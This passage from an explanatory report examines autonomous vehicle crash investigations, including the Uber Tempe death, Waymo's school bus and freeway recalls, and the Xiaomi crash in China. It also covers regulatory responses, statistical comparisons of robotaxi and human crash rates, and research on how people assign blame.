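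Tesla's records could show whether the system was on, whether the driver had overridden it (as in the Texas crash), and whether the driver or the software braked, and when. If the software braked as early as a working system could have, it was merely present. If it braked late, it may have contributed, and so may the driver who was supposed to be supervising it. A medical examiner would have to work out which impact killed the man, and investigators would have to check 70 mph against the local limit. Whether a competent human would have avoided him depends on how far away he became visible. A car at that speed covers 103 feet a second and needs roughly 200 feet to stop once the brakes are fully on.

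### What Uber's car detected in Tempe

Answering such questions properly can take a long time. The NTSB spent 20 months investigating Elaine Herzberg's death, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash almost second by second. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 45 mph with one employee in the driver's seat.

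The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The software had no goal for "other", so it predicted that such an object would stay where it was.

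| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
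| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when she was about 350 feet away. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road from left to right. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, the goals it could assign to pedestrians did not include crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers.

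### Why the car did not brake

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second when a situation called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, or for a very abrupt change in braking. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, which is also dangerous. It expected the safety driver to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the second began.

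After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the pause mattered. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it registered the emergency, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision, and the software's best chance to avoid it came in the preceding four seconds.

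The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

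### The driver, the company and the state

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

A competent human driver would probably have avoided killing Herzberg. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found that visibility was much better than the dashcam video suggested. In the video, the crash looks almost unavoidable because she appears out of the darkness only about two seconds before the impact. From sight lines and braking tests, the investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent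 the crash.

The board also asked why nobody at Uber had noticed that the safety driver wasn't watching the road. People who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency. This driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two employees per car to one. Cameras filmed its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained nine, so it had ample warning that the problem went beyond one driver. It had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

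The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against driver complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross the road with drugs in her body that can impair judgment, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

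By the test set out above, Uber's software contributed to the death but was not the main cause, since the death also required a supervisor who wasn't watching. If the "system" includes the safety driver and the company's arrangements for supervising her, it was the main cause, because Uber expected jaywalking. Investigators should state which meaning they are using, because "the software was not the main cause" can be true and still mislead a resident deciding whether to trust Uber. Traffic law doesn't settle the question of cause either. Arizona required Herzberg to yield, but also required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbade them to watch video.

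Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. A week later, on March 26, Arizona's governor told the transport department to suspend the company's testing in the state, which prevented Uber from restarting there when it chose. The suspension applied only to Uber and did not change the rules under which the company had been testing. A 2015 executive order had let companies test without applying for permission. An order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement only if nobody was in the car, and the department had no process for checking the statement. In November 2019, the board noted that other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

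### Three kinds of investigator

An operator's lawyers, a regulator and a safety board can all examine the same crash, but they differ in what evidence they can obtain and how they can use it.

| | Operator's law firm | Regulator | Safety board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Quinn Emanuel, for Cruise | NHTSA, on Waymo and school buses | NTSB, on Tempe |
| Access | Staff and internal messages, as far as the client allows | Can demand video, documents and explanations | Company data, site tests and outside records |
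| Independence | Works for the company | Separate from the company, but its own rules may be at issue | Separate from the company and the regulator |
| Speed | About four months | Generally 4 to 18 months | 20 months |
| Power | Can advise its client | Can compel recalls and seek fines | Can recommend changes |

A company's own review is often the quickest way to find something worth fixing. Uber commissioned an external review that recommended unannounced checks on safety drivers. The company had acted on much of the review's advice before it resumed testing, 11 months before the board reported. But outsiders have little reason to accept a favourable conclusion from a firm the company hired, as with Quinn Emanuel's finding on Cruise's intent.

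A regulator can demand evidence whether or not the company wants to cooperate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about cars passing school buses, asked for video of each incident covering at least 30 seconds before and after the possible violation. It also asked for video of any help from remote staff, a reconstruction of the path the car was planning, and an explanation of the software's decision. Failing to answer fully could cost Waymo $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million. But a regulator may be less willing to examine its own part in a death. The NTSB could fault NHTSA for a system in which companies submitted safety self-assessments voluntarily and the agency published no evaluation of them.

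Even an independent safety board relies on the company's engineers. The NTSB makes the organisations that know the equipment "parties" to an investigation, and in Tempe these were Uber, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department. Uber supplied the car's logs and a playback of what its sensors had recorded. Investigators found that Uber's data on the car's speed and movements matched data from Volvo's separate recorders. They could not use Volvo's recorders to confirm how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the board depended on Uber's records for the most important part of the story.

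### Findings without blame

Federal regulations describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and a statute keeps the board's reports out of civil suits for damages. The reasoning resembles the case for NASA's confidential reports from pilots, since people are more likely to be frank if their words won't lead to a lawsuit against them. Blame can also end an inquiry too soon. An investigator looking for a culprit in Tempe could have stopped at the safety driver, whom prosecutors later charged, and not examined the disabled brakes and unwatched cameras. Another company could then have repeated those mistakes.

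The public may not distinguish between causing a crash and being to blame for it. The board's statement of probable cause lists the safety driver first and Uber second, which is easy to read as a ranking of guilt. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticising the driver, Uber, NHTSA and Herzberg herself. He acknowledged that some people might consider his remarks about Herzberg victim-blaming.

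The NTSB made six recommendations after the Tempe crash. It asked NHTSA to make the safety self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and Arizona to have experts review each company's plans before allowing tests. It also asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, and the association of state motor vehicle officials to urge other states to review applications. In letters sent that December, the NTSB (2019) requested responses within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days, but neither NHTSA nor Arizona had to do more than reply.

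Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018 without waiting for a recommendation. Its officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. To test above 25 mph, a company would need a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a single driver. The permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, which officials attributed to the value of the state's approval. Companies that want a state's trust may follow advice it can't enforce, though they have less reason to if they already have all the permission they need.

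The NTSB's warnings about inattentive drivers show how slowly recommendations can work. After the 2016 Florida crash, the board asked six carmakers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention, and most replied with plans. It again found overreliance on automation in a 2018 Tesla crash in Culver City, California. In March 2026, it reported that overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance, and again called for better driver monitoring and stronger federal standards.

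### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Investigators can also study a fault before it kills anyone. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a news report about one such incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that there had been others.

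In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and moved off. Waymo updated the software by November 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions, though Michigan Public (2025) quoted a letter from Austin's school district that described a Waymo passing a bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service around Austin's schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

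By the time the safety board opened its own investigation in January 2026, the district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The evidence came from cameras on the buses, so the district didn't have to rely on Waymo to learn what the cars were doing.

An incident on January 12 had a cause that the recall report did not cover. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The Waymo clearly broke a rule. Five human drivers also passed the bus, but that does not excuse the Waymo, because a competent driver would have waited.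 Correcting the software's reasoning about obstruction would not have prevented the assistant's mistake, so the company also has to look at what its remote staff can see and how they decide.

The NTSB later added an incident from March 25 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). In November, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, since most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but its vehicles could have committed violations without being cited.

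An early inquiry has advantages. Investigators had many similar incidents to compare, and they didn't have to explain a death to a grieving family. But an inquiry doesn't protect anyone until somebody acts on its findings. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it might not appear until 2027 or 2028. Until then, the children of Austin depend on Waymo's own fixes, NHTSA and their bus drivers.

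### Whether an inquiry changes trust

There is little evidence that independent inquiries change public trust. The polls after Herzberg's death were conducted 19 months before the board's report, so they can't measure its effect. The drop in the level of fear AAA measured between 2019 and 2021 followed the report, but too much else happened in those two years to credit the report with the change. Pennsylvania's response, the clearest sign of an institution adjusting after the Tempe crash, came before the board published its findings.

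An experiment could test the idea more directly by giving everyone the same account of a fatal crash and the same findings, but attributing the findings to the company's lawyers for some readers and to a regulator or a safety board for others. Poortinga and Pidgeon's work on genetically modified food suggests that the source would matter most to people who had not already made up their minds. The findings would have to clear the company in some versions of the experiment and find it careless in others, because a credible inquiry ought to raise trust in the first case and lower it in the second.

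## Deciding whether to continue, restrict or ban the system

An emergency halt and a lasting measure are separate decisions. The halt comes in the first hours or days, when hardly anyone knows what went wrong, and the lasting measure comes once investigators have at least a rough account of the cause. After Elaine Herzberg's death, Uber had to decide within a day whether its other cars should keep driving, but the NTSB took 20 months to explain what had happened. People who treat the two as one decision may keep a system running because nobody has proved a fault yet, or leave a halt in place long after the reason for it has gone.

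### The emergency halt

Suppose one of Larkway's robotaxis has killed someone, and the fleet drives two million miles a week. If Larkway stops the fleet, assume its passengers travel the same distance with human drivers. At roughly the American average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, 0.022 deaths a week would be expected. If Larkway keeps the fleet running and the cars share a fault that kills once every ten million miles, the expected number is 0.2 deaths a week. Even if cars without the fault never killed anyone, a halt would save lives on average if the chance of such a fault exceeded 11 percent (0.022 ÷ 0.2). Few engineers could honestly give a lower estimate the morning after an unexplained death. For a milder fault that kills once every 50 million miles, the break-even chance rises to 55 percent.

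The length of the halt doesn't affect this calculation, because each extra week adds equally to both sides. The probability of a fault does change as engineers read the logs and replay the crash in simulation. A halt should end when the evidence brings that probability below the break-even point, and whoever orders the halt should say in advance what evidence would be enough.

A halt can also be limited to one setting if the danger is clearly confined to it. When Waymo cars drove into freeway roadworks in May 2026, the company took its cars off freeways the next day but kept them running on city streets.

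### Five measures and the facts that justify them

The long-term decision to continue, restrict or ban the system should depend on whether anyone understands the fault, whether it can happen again, whether other operators have the same fault, and what people would use instead.

| Measure, from mildest to most severe | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with monitoring | The system did not contribute to the death, or the fault cannot recur | Waymo in Dallas, August 2026 |
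| Software recall | Engineers understand the fault and have a tested fix, and the risk is tolerable until every car has it | Waymo's recall over police hand signals, November 2026 |
| Limits on place or conditions | The fault may recur, but only in situations the cars can avoid | California's freeway restriction on Waymo, November 2026 |
| Suspension of the operator | The fault could recur anywhere, or nobody can rely on what the operator reports | Cruise in California, October 2023 |
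| Ban on the class | Other operators share the fault, or nobody can tell which ones do, and people have safer alternatives | Nuclear phase-outs |

Authorities can combine these measures. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might drive onto flooded roads. While engineers worked on the software, the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026). Without such limits, a recall is only as effective as its fix. In Austin, Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a recall.

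Regulators can use only the measures that the law gives them. Until April 2026, the California DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but could not restrict one. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes one case that shows the effect. In October 2021, a rounding error made the software in a Pony.ai test car miscalculate the car's position and shut down. Within two and a half seconds, the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The company fixed the code at once, and NHTSA was satisfied with the fix, which concerned three vehicles. The DMV still withdrew the company's permit, a severe response to a fault that was already understood, and required a safety driver when it restored the permit late the next year.

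With Cruise, the same gap in the law had the opposite effect. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV did not want to take the company off the road altogether, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The remaining cars ran the same software, and two months later one of them dragged a pedestrian. Halving the fleet roughly halved how often a software fault could hurt someone, but it did not fix the fault.

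Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can also shorten an operator's hours or require a person in the car. The operator can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

### One death in 270 million miles

After a death, people often ask whether the system still kills less often than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel. NHTSA estimated the national death rate at 1.20 per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. At a rate of 1.1, about 3 deaths would be expected if average drivers covered the same distance as Waymo.

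Deaths are rare and mostly independent, so the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count. If μ is the expected number of deaths, the chance of exactly k deaths is e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!. The chance of no deaths is e^(−μ).

| Deaths per 100 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of none | Chance of at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | 2.9 | 5.6% | 22% |
| 1.10 | 3.0 | 5.1% | 20% |
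| 1.20 | 3.3 | 3.9% | 16% |

A fleet no safer than average would therefore have about a one-in-twenty chance of covering this distance without a death, and a one-in-five chance of covering it with at most one. Covering it without a death is good evidence that a fleet is safer than average. One death weakens that evidence, but is still fewer than expected.

If the cars are either as deadly as average drivers or a fifth as deadly, each death divides the odds that they are the safer kind by five. A record of no deaths is about 11 times as likely if the cars are the safer kind, and a record of one death is still about twice as likely. A record of two deaths is about 2.3 times as likely if the cars are only average. A fleet with no deaths needs about 272 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it beats a rate of 1.1, and a fleet with one death needs about 431 million.

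Applying this to Waymo's real record requires deciding which deaths to count. According to the California State Assembly's June paper, companies running automated vehicles had reported two deaths to NHTSA since 2021. One occurred in the 2025 San Francisco pile-up, where the Waymo was present but did not cause the crash. A fair comparison has to include that death because the human rate includes every death, whoever was at fault. If both reported deaths count against Waymo, an average fleet would have had two or fewer deaths 43 percent of the time, so the record doesn't show whether Waymo is safer than average.

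However, that comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because NHTSA's rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, whereas a tally of deaths "involving a Waymo" counts a death in full even if two other cars collided first. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. If the average fatal crash involves one and a half vehicles, the expected number of deaths involving a Waymo over the distance its cars have driven rises to about 4.5, and the chance of two or fewer falls to 18 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on the counting rule, which most people who quote these figures never mention.

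Crash rates also depend on the kind of road. The national rate combines city streets with rural highways, where Waymo hardly operates. Human crash rates vary widely even between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles on the kinds of streets Waymo uses, compared with 0.10 in Phoenix. A fleet could therefore appear to become safer just by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix.

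Software changes are harder to correct for. Waymo's cars drove the 271.3 million miles using many versions of the software, and a new version can be worse in some respects. One release, for example, led the cars to pass school buses. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made this objection to Waymo's figures in an interview with Sataua. Old miles are still useful evidence, because a company that has improved its software for years will probably keep improving it, but they are poor evidence about a fault introduced by a recent update.

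### What crash rates add

Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide firmer evidence. Over the same 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets. It had 3 such crashes, where about 58 would be expected, and that difference is far too large to be explained by chance. Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where about 93 would be expected. The smallest of the clear improvements was in front-to-rear collisions, which fell by about half. This makes sense because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

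IIHS reached a similar conclusion from older data. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Counting error alone puts the reduction anywhere from roughly 59 to 75 percent. IIHS also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

| Area | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Injury crashes to June 2026 (Waymo) | Serious injury or death to June 2026 (Waymo) |
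|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower | 90% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower | 94% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower | 100% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower | 100% lower |
| All areas | 68% lower | 82% lower | 95% lower |

The IIHS result for Austin comes from a small sample and is little cause for concern. The gap in San Francisco is more interesting, though it could be partly explained by the two studies counting different crashes. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and busier neighbourhoods have more crashes. The adjustment is reasonable, but the estimated benefit then depends partly on a model.

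There are other reasons for caution. Both studies rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious category until it gets a police report, which could make its latest figures look slightly too good. But it makes no allowance for serious crashes that human drivers never report, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers only, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive.

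The serious-injury figure also combines deaths with injuries. If both deaths that companies had reported by June involved a Waymo, most of its three serious crashes were fatal. The 95 percent figure would then mainly be evidence that the cars seriously injure fewer people. They probably also kill fewer people, given how many crashes they avoid, but the death count is not yet enough to confirm it.

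Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, which is the most important limitation for anyone deciding about freeway use. IIHS's data end in 2024, before Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A 95 percent reduction on city streets does not show how the same car will behave among traffic cones at 65 mph.

### California's freeway restrictions

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how it tracked closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger, said in ABC7 San Francisco's *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (2026) that his car went through the cones and sped up, and that a highway patrol officer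 chased it.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes. The cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a closure. It began installing the software on June 16 and putting cars back on freeways nine days later. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that passenger rides on freeways would resume from late July, starting in Phoenix. Gizmodo quoted Waymo's statement that service would resume everywhere, "including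 areas with construction". In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's passenger safety plan for a larger service area. Institutional trust in Waymo seemed to have recovered within three months.

The correction did not prevent further incidents involving closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to use the shoulder to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and video of the incident spread widely. Nobody was hurt in any of these incidents, and no car hit anything.

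The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept driving into places where construction crews were working. A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* stressed that this had happened after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo had imposed the May restriction itself, but the November one was a DMV order, and it covered both the company's commercial and driverless testing permits. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. It kept operating on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

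On November 20, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for a fault that made cars move off despite police hand signals, which Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that problem, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo's recall filings support a few explanations for why the first correction failed, but do not establish which is right. The June software improved recognition of construction zones but may still have missed some. The June recall also covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) noted at the time that the sixth-generation vans should not be affected, yet the November recall includes them. Software that had learned to recognise roadworks also might not recognise a police traffic break, which has no cones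 or signs.

Waymo also had little chance to discover that the fix was inadequate before relying on it, because the cars were unlikely to meet many unusual closures in nine days. The incidents came in clusters, seven on one day and three on another, because cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same set of cones. August may have been quiet only because no closure confused them. It would therefore be better to measure success by the number of separate closures the cars handled correctly than by miles driven. Under a rule of thumb called the rule of three, handling n closures without a mistake gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in n, so 300 different closures would put it below one percent. Even that may be too high if the cars meet closures every night. Waymo could gather this evidence with specialists in the cars, which would put road crews at less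 risk.

The November order is close to a model of a limited measure. The fault recurred after a fix, nobody had shown that they fully understood it, and it arose mainly on one kind of road, which the cars can avoid. Passengers could still ride on city streets, and the order did not restrict other operators. Its weakness is the unclear condition for lifting it. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable. "Other hazards" could mean almost anything, so neither Waymo nor the public can tell how much proof would be enough.

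### China after the Xiaomi crash

A crash at roadworks in China had already killed three university students. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver assistance on. Repairs had closed part of the road and diverted traffic to the other side. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, but the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. At 116 km/h, a car covers 32 metres every second, so a driver who had been relying on the system had almost no time to work out what was happening.

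Two and a half weeks later, China's industry ministry met representatives of nearly 60 carmakers and told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, and to stop testing unproven features on customers through remote updates. In September, Xiaomi recalled more than 110,000 SU7s for a software update because the highway assistance could fail to recognise or respond to unusual situations. That month the ministry also published a draft safety standard for all driver assistance systems, meant to apply from 2027.

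These rules applied even to companies that had no part in the crash, but they did not ban drivers from using the systems. Applying them to everyone was fair because many Chinese carmakers had advertised in similar language, so drivers of other brands were just as likely to overtrust their cars. The rules on names address only the driver's half of the problem. A driver who knows the car's limits will watch the road and may see a barrier early, but the car still has to recognise the closure in time, and only the recall and the technical standard deal with that. California had a simpler remedy because Waymo controls where its cars go, while Xiaomi's customers decide where to drive theirs.

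China had announced tighter control of driver-assistance updates in February 2025, a month before the fatal crash, so the deaths probably sped up and toughened rules that were already on the way. Many buyers still had enough confidence in Xiaomi to order its cars. In June 2025, the company reported 289,000 orders for its next car within an hour, although those buyers may have liked the price and cared little about the driver assistance. In December, the ministry approved the first two car models that could drive themselves under limited conditions, so it still had confidence in automation.

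### The case for a wide ban

A ban on all driverless cars is easiest to defend when the authorities cannot tell which operators share a fault, as is often the case after a death. Without mileage figures from Waymo's competitors, nobody knows whether their cars are safer than human drivers. If one of those cars kills someone, a regulator who lets the rest continue is relying on Waymo's safety record to judge other companies' cars.

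Software can also do more widespread harm than a careless driver, because one bad update can put the same mistake in thousands of cars overnight. Waymo's freeway incidents showed this on a small scale. They also showed that a company can understand a fault well enough to write a recall report and still not fix it. If that can happen to the operator with the best record, the public has reason to doubt assurances from the others. Pedestrians never agreed to accept this risk, and most cities managed without robotaxis until a few years ago. A ban now would inconvenience relatively few people, but it would be far more disruptive once a city depended on the cars.

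Even people who admire the technology find some of this persuasive. Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to expand. He was arguing for a high standard rather than a ban, but a strict regulator who agreed with him could keep every operator off the road until it met that standard.

### The case against

A ban would shift robotaxi trips to human drivers. By Waymo's figures, every 100 million miles shifted from its cars would add about 20 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and about 310 crashes with any injury. Even if Waymo has overstated its advantage by a factor of two, the ban would cause about ten additional serious crashes over that distance. The true number would be lower if some passengers took the bus or stayed at home. It is very hard to weigh these harms fairly against the death that prompted the ban, because the robotaxi's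 victim is known by name and has a grieving family, while the people hurt in the additional crashes would never learn that the ban had played a part, and no politician would have to answer to them.

A wide ban also gives companies less reason to be careful. If regulators ban Larkway's competitors whenever a Larkway car kills someone, those competitors gain less from spending on safety or publishing their mileage. The ban also stops the driving that could show whether a fix works. Regulators can deal more directly with operators whose safety is unknown by making mileage and crash data a condition of every permit. California's new rules already require operators to report miles travelled, and a company that refuses can lose its permit without affecting other companies' permits.

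On the present evidence, the case against a wide ban is stronger for city streets than for freeways. Waymo's advantage over human drivers on city streets is large enough to hold under quite sceptical assumptions, but neither Waymo nor IIHS has shown that the cars are safer on freeways. The case is also much stronger for Waymo than for the rest of the industry. A newer company whose car kills someone in its first ten million miles cannot use Waymo's 271 million miles as evidence that its own cars are safe. Until it has its own record, the regulator should judge it on whether it can explain the death and show that its cars will not cause another in the same way.

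## Assigning responsibility for the death

Prosecutors, lawyers and the public argue about who is responsible for the death while regulators decide what to do about the other cars. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, four parties could be held responsible. The safety driver was supposed to be watching the road. Uber wrote the software and decided how closely to supervise its drivers. Volvo manufactured the car, though Uber had disabled its automatic emergency braking. Arizona's transport department had allowed the tests with little scrutiny. Fewer parties are usually involved when the car is a Tesla, because one company made both the car and the software, and the customer is the supervisor. A driverless taxi has no supervisor in the car.

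Criminal guilt, civil liability and public blame follow different rules. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can lead to prison. In a civil suit, the family asks for money and generally has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. A civil jury can also divide responsibility, as in Benavides v. Tesla, where the jury assigned Tesla a third. The public has no standard of proof, and someone can consider both the driver and the company fully to blame.

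A company can avoid criminal charges and still pay the family, and it can pay without admitting fault. Cruise faced a criminal charge after its San Francisco crash, but for its false report rather than for dragging the pedestrian. Regulators seldom face criminal charges or civil claims, though the NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight of self-driving car tests.

### Experiments on blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Participants read about a car with a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who monitored and could step in. In some versions a human drove and a machine monitored, and in others the roles were reversed, as with Autopilot. The car always killed a pedestrian. In some versions the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver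 swerved into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In others the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve away, so both made mistakes. Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more than the other, by about 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. Whether the driver at fault was human or machine made no reliable difference. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more in all five studies, but the size of the gap varied widely.

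| Study | People in the comparison | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions of a crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions of a crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

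The difference arose because people blamed the machine less when a human was there. In the second study, a fully automated car that hit the pedestrian scored 75.6. A machine that made the same mistake scored 59.5 if a human was supposed to monitor it, and 48.5 if it was only the backup for a human driver.

Awad and Levine concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in cars that share control with a driver, and that juries will tend to excuse the manufacturers. They therefore suggested federal safety standards. They noted that before the 1960s American carmakers had little liability for injuries to a car's occupants, because people blamed crashes on bad driving, and that new laws were needed to make carmakers design safer cars.

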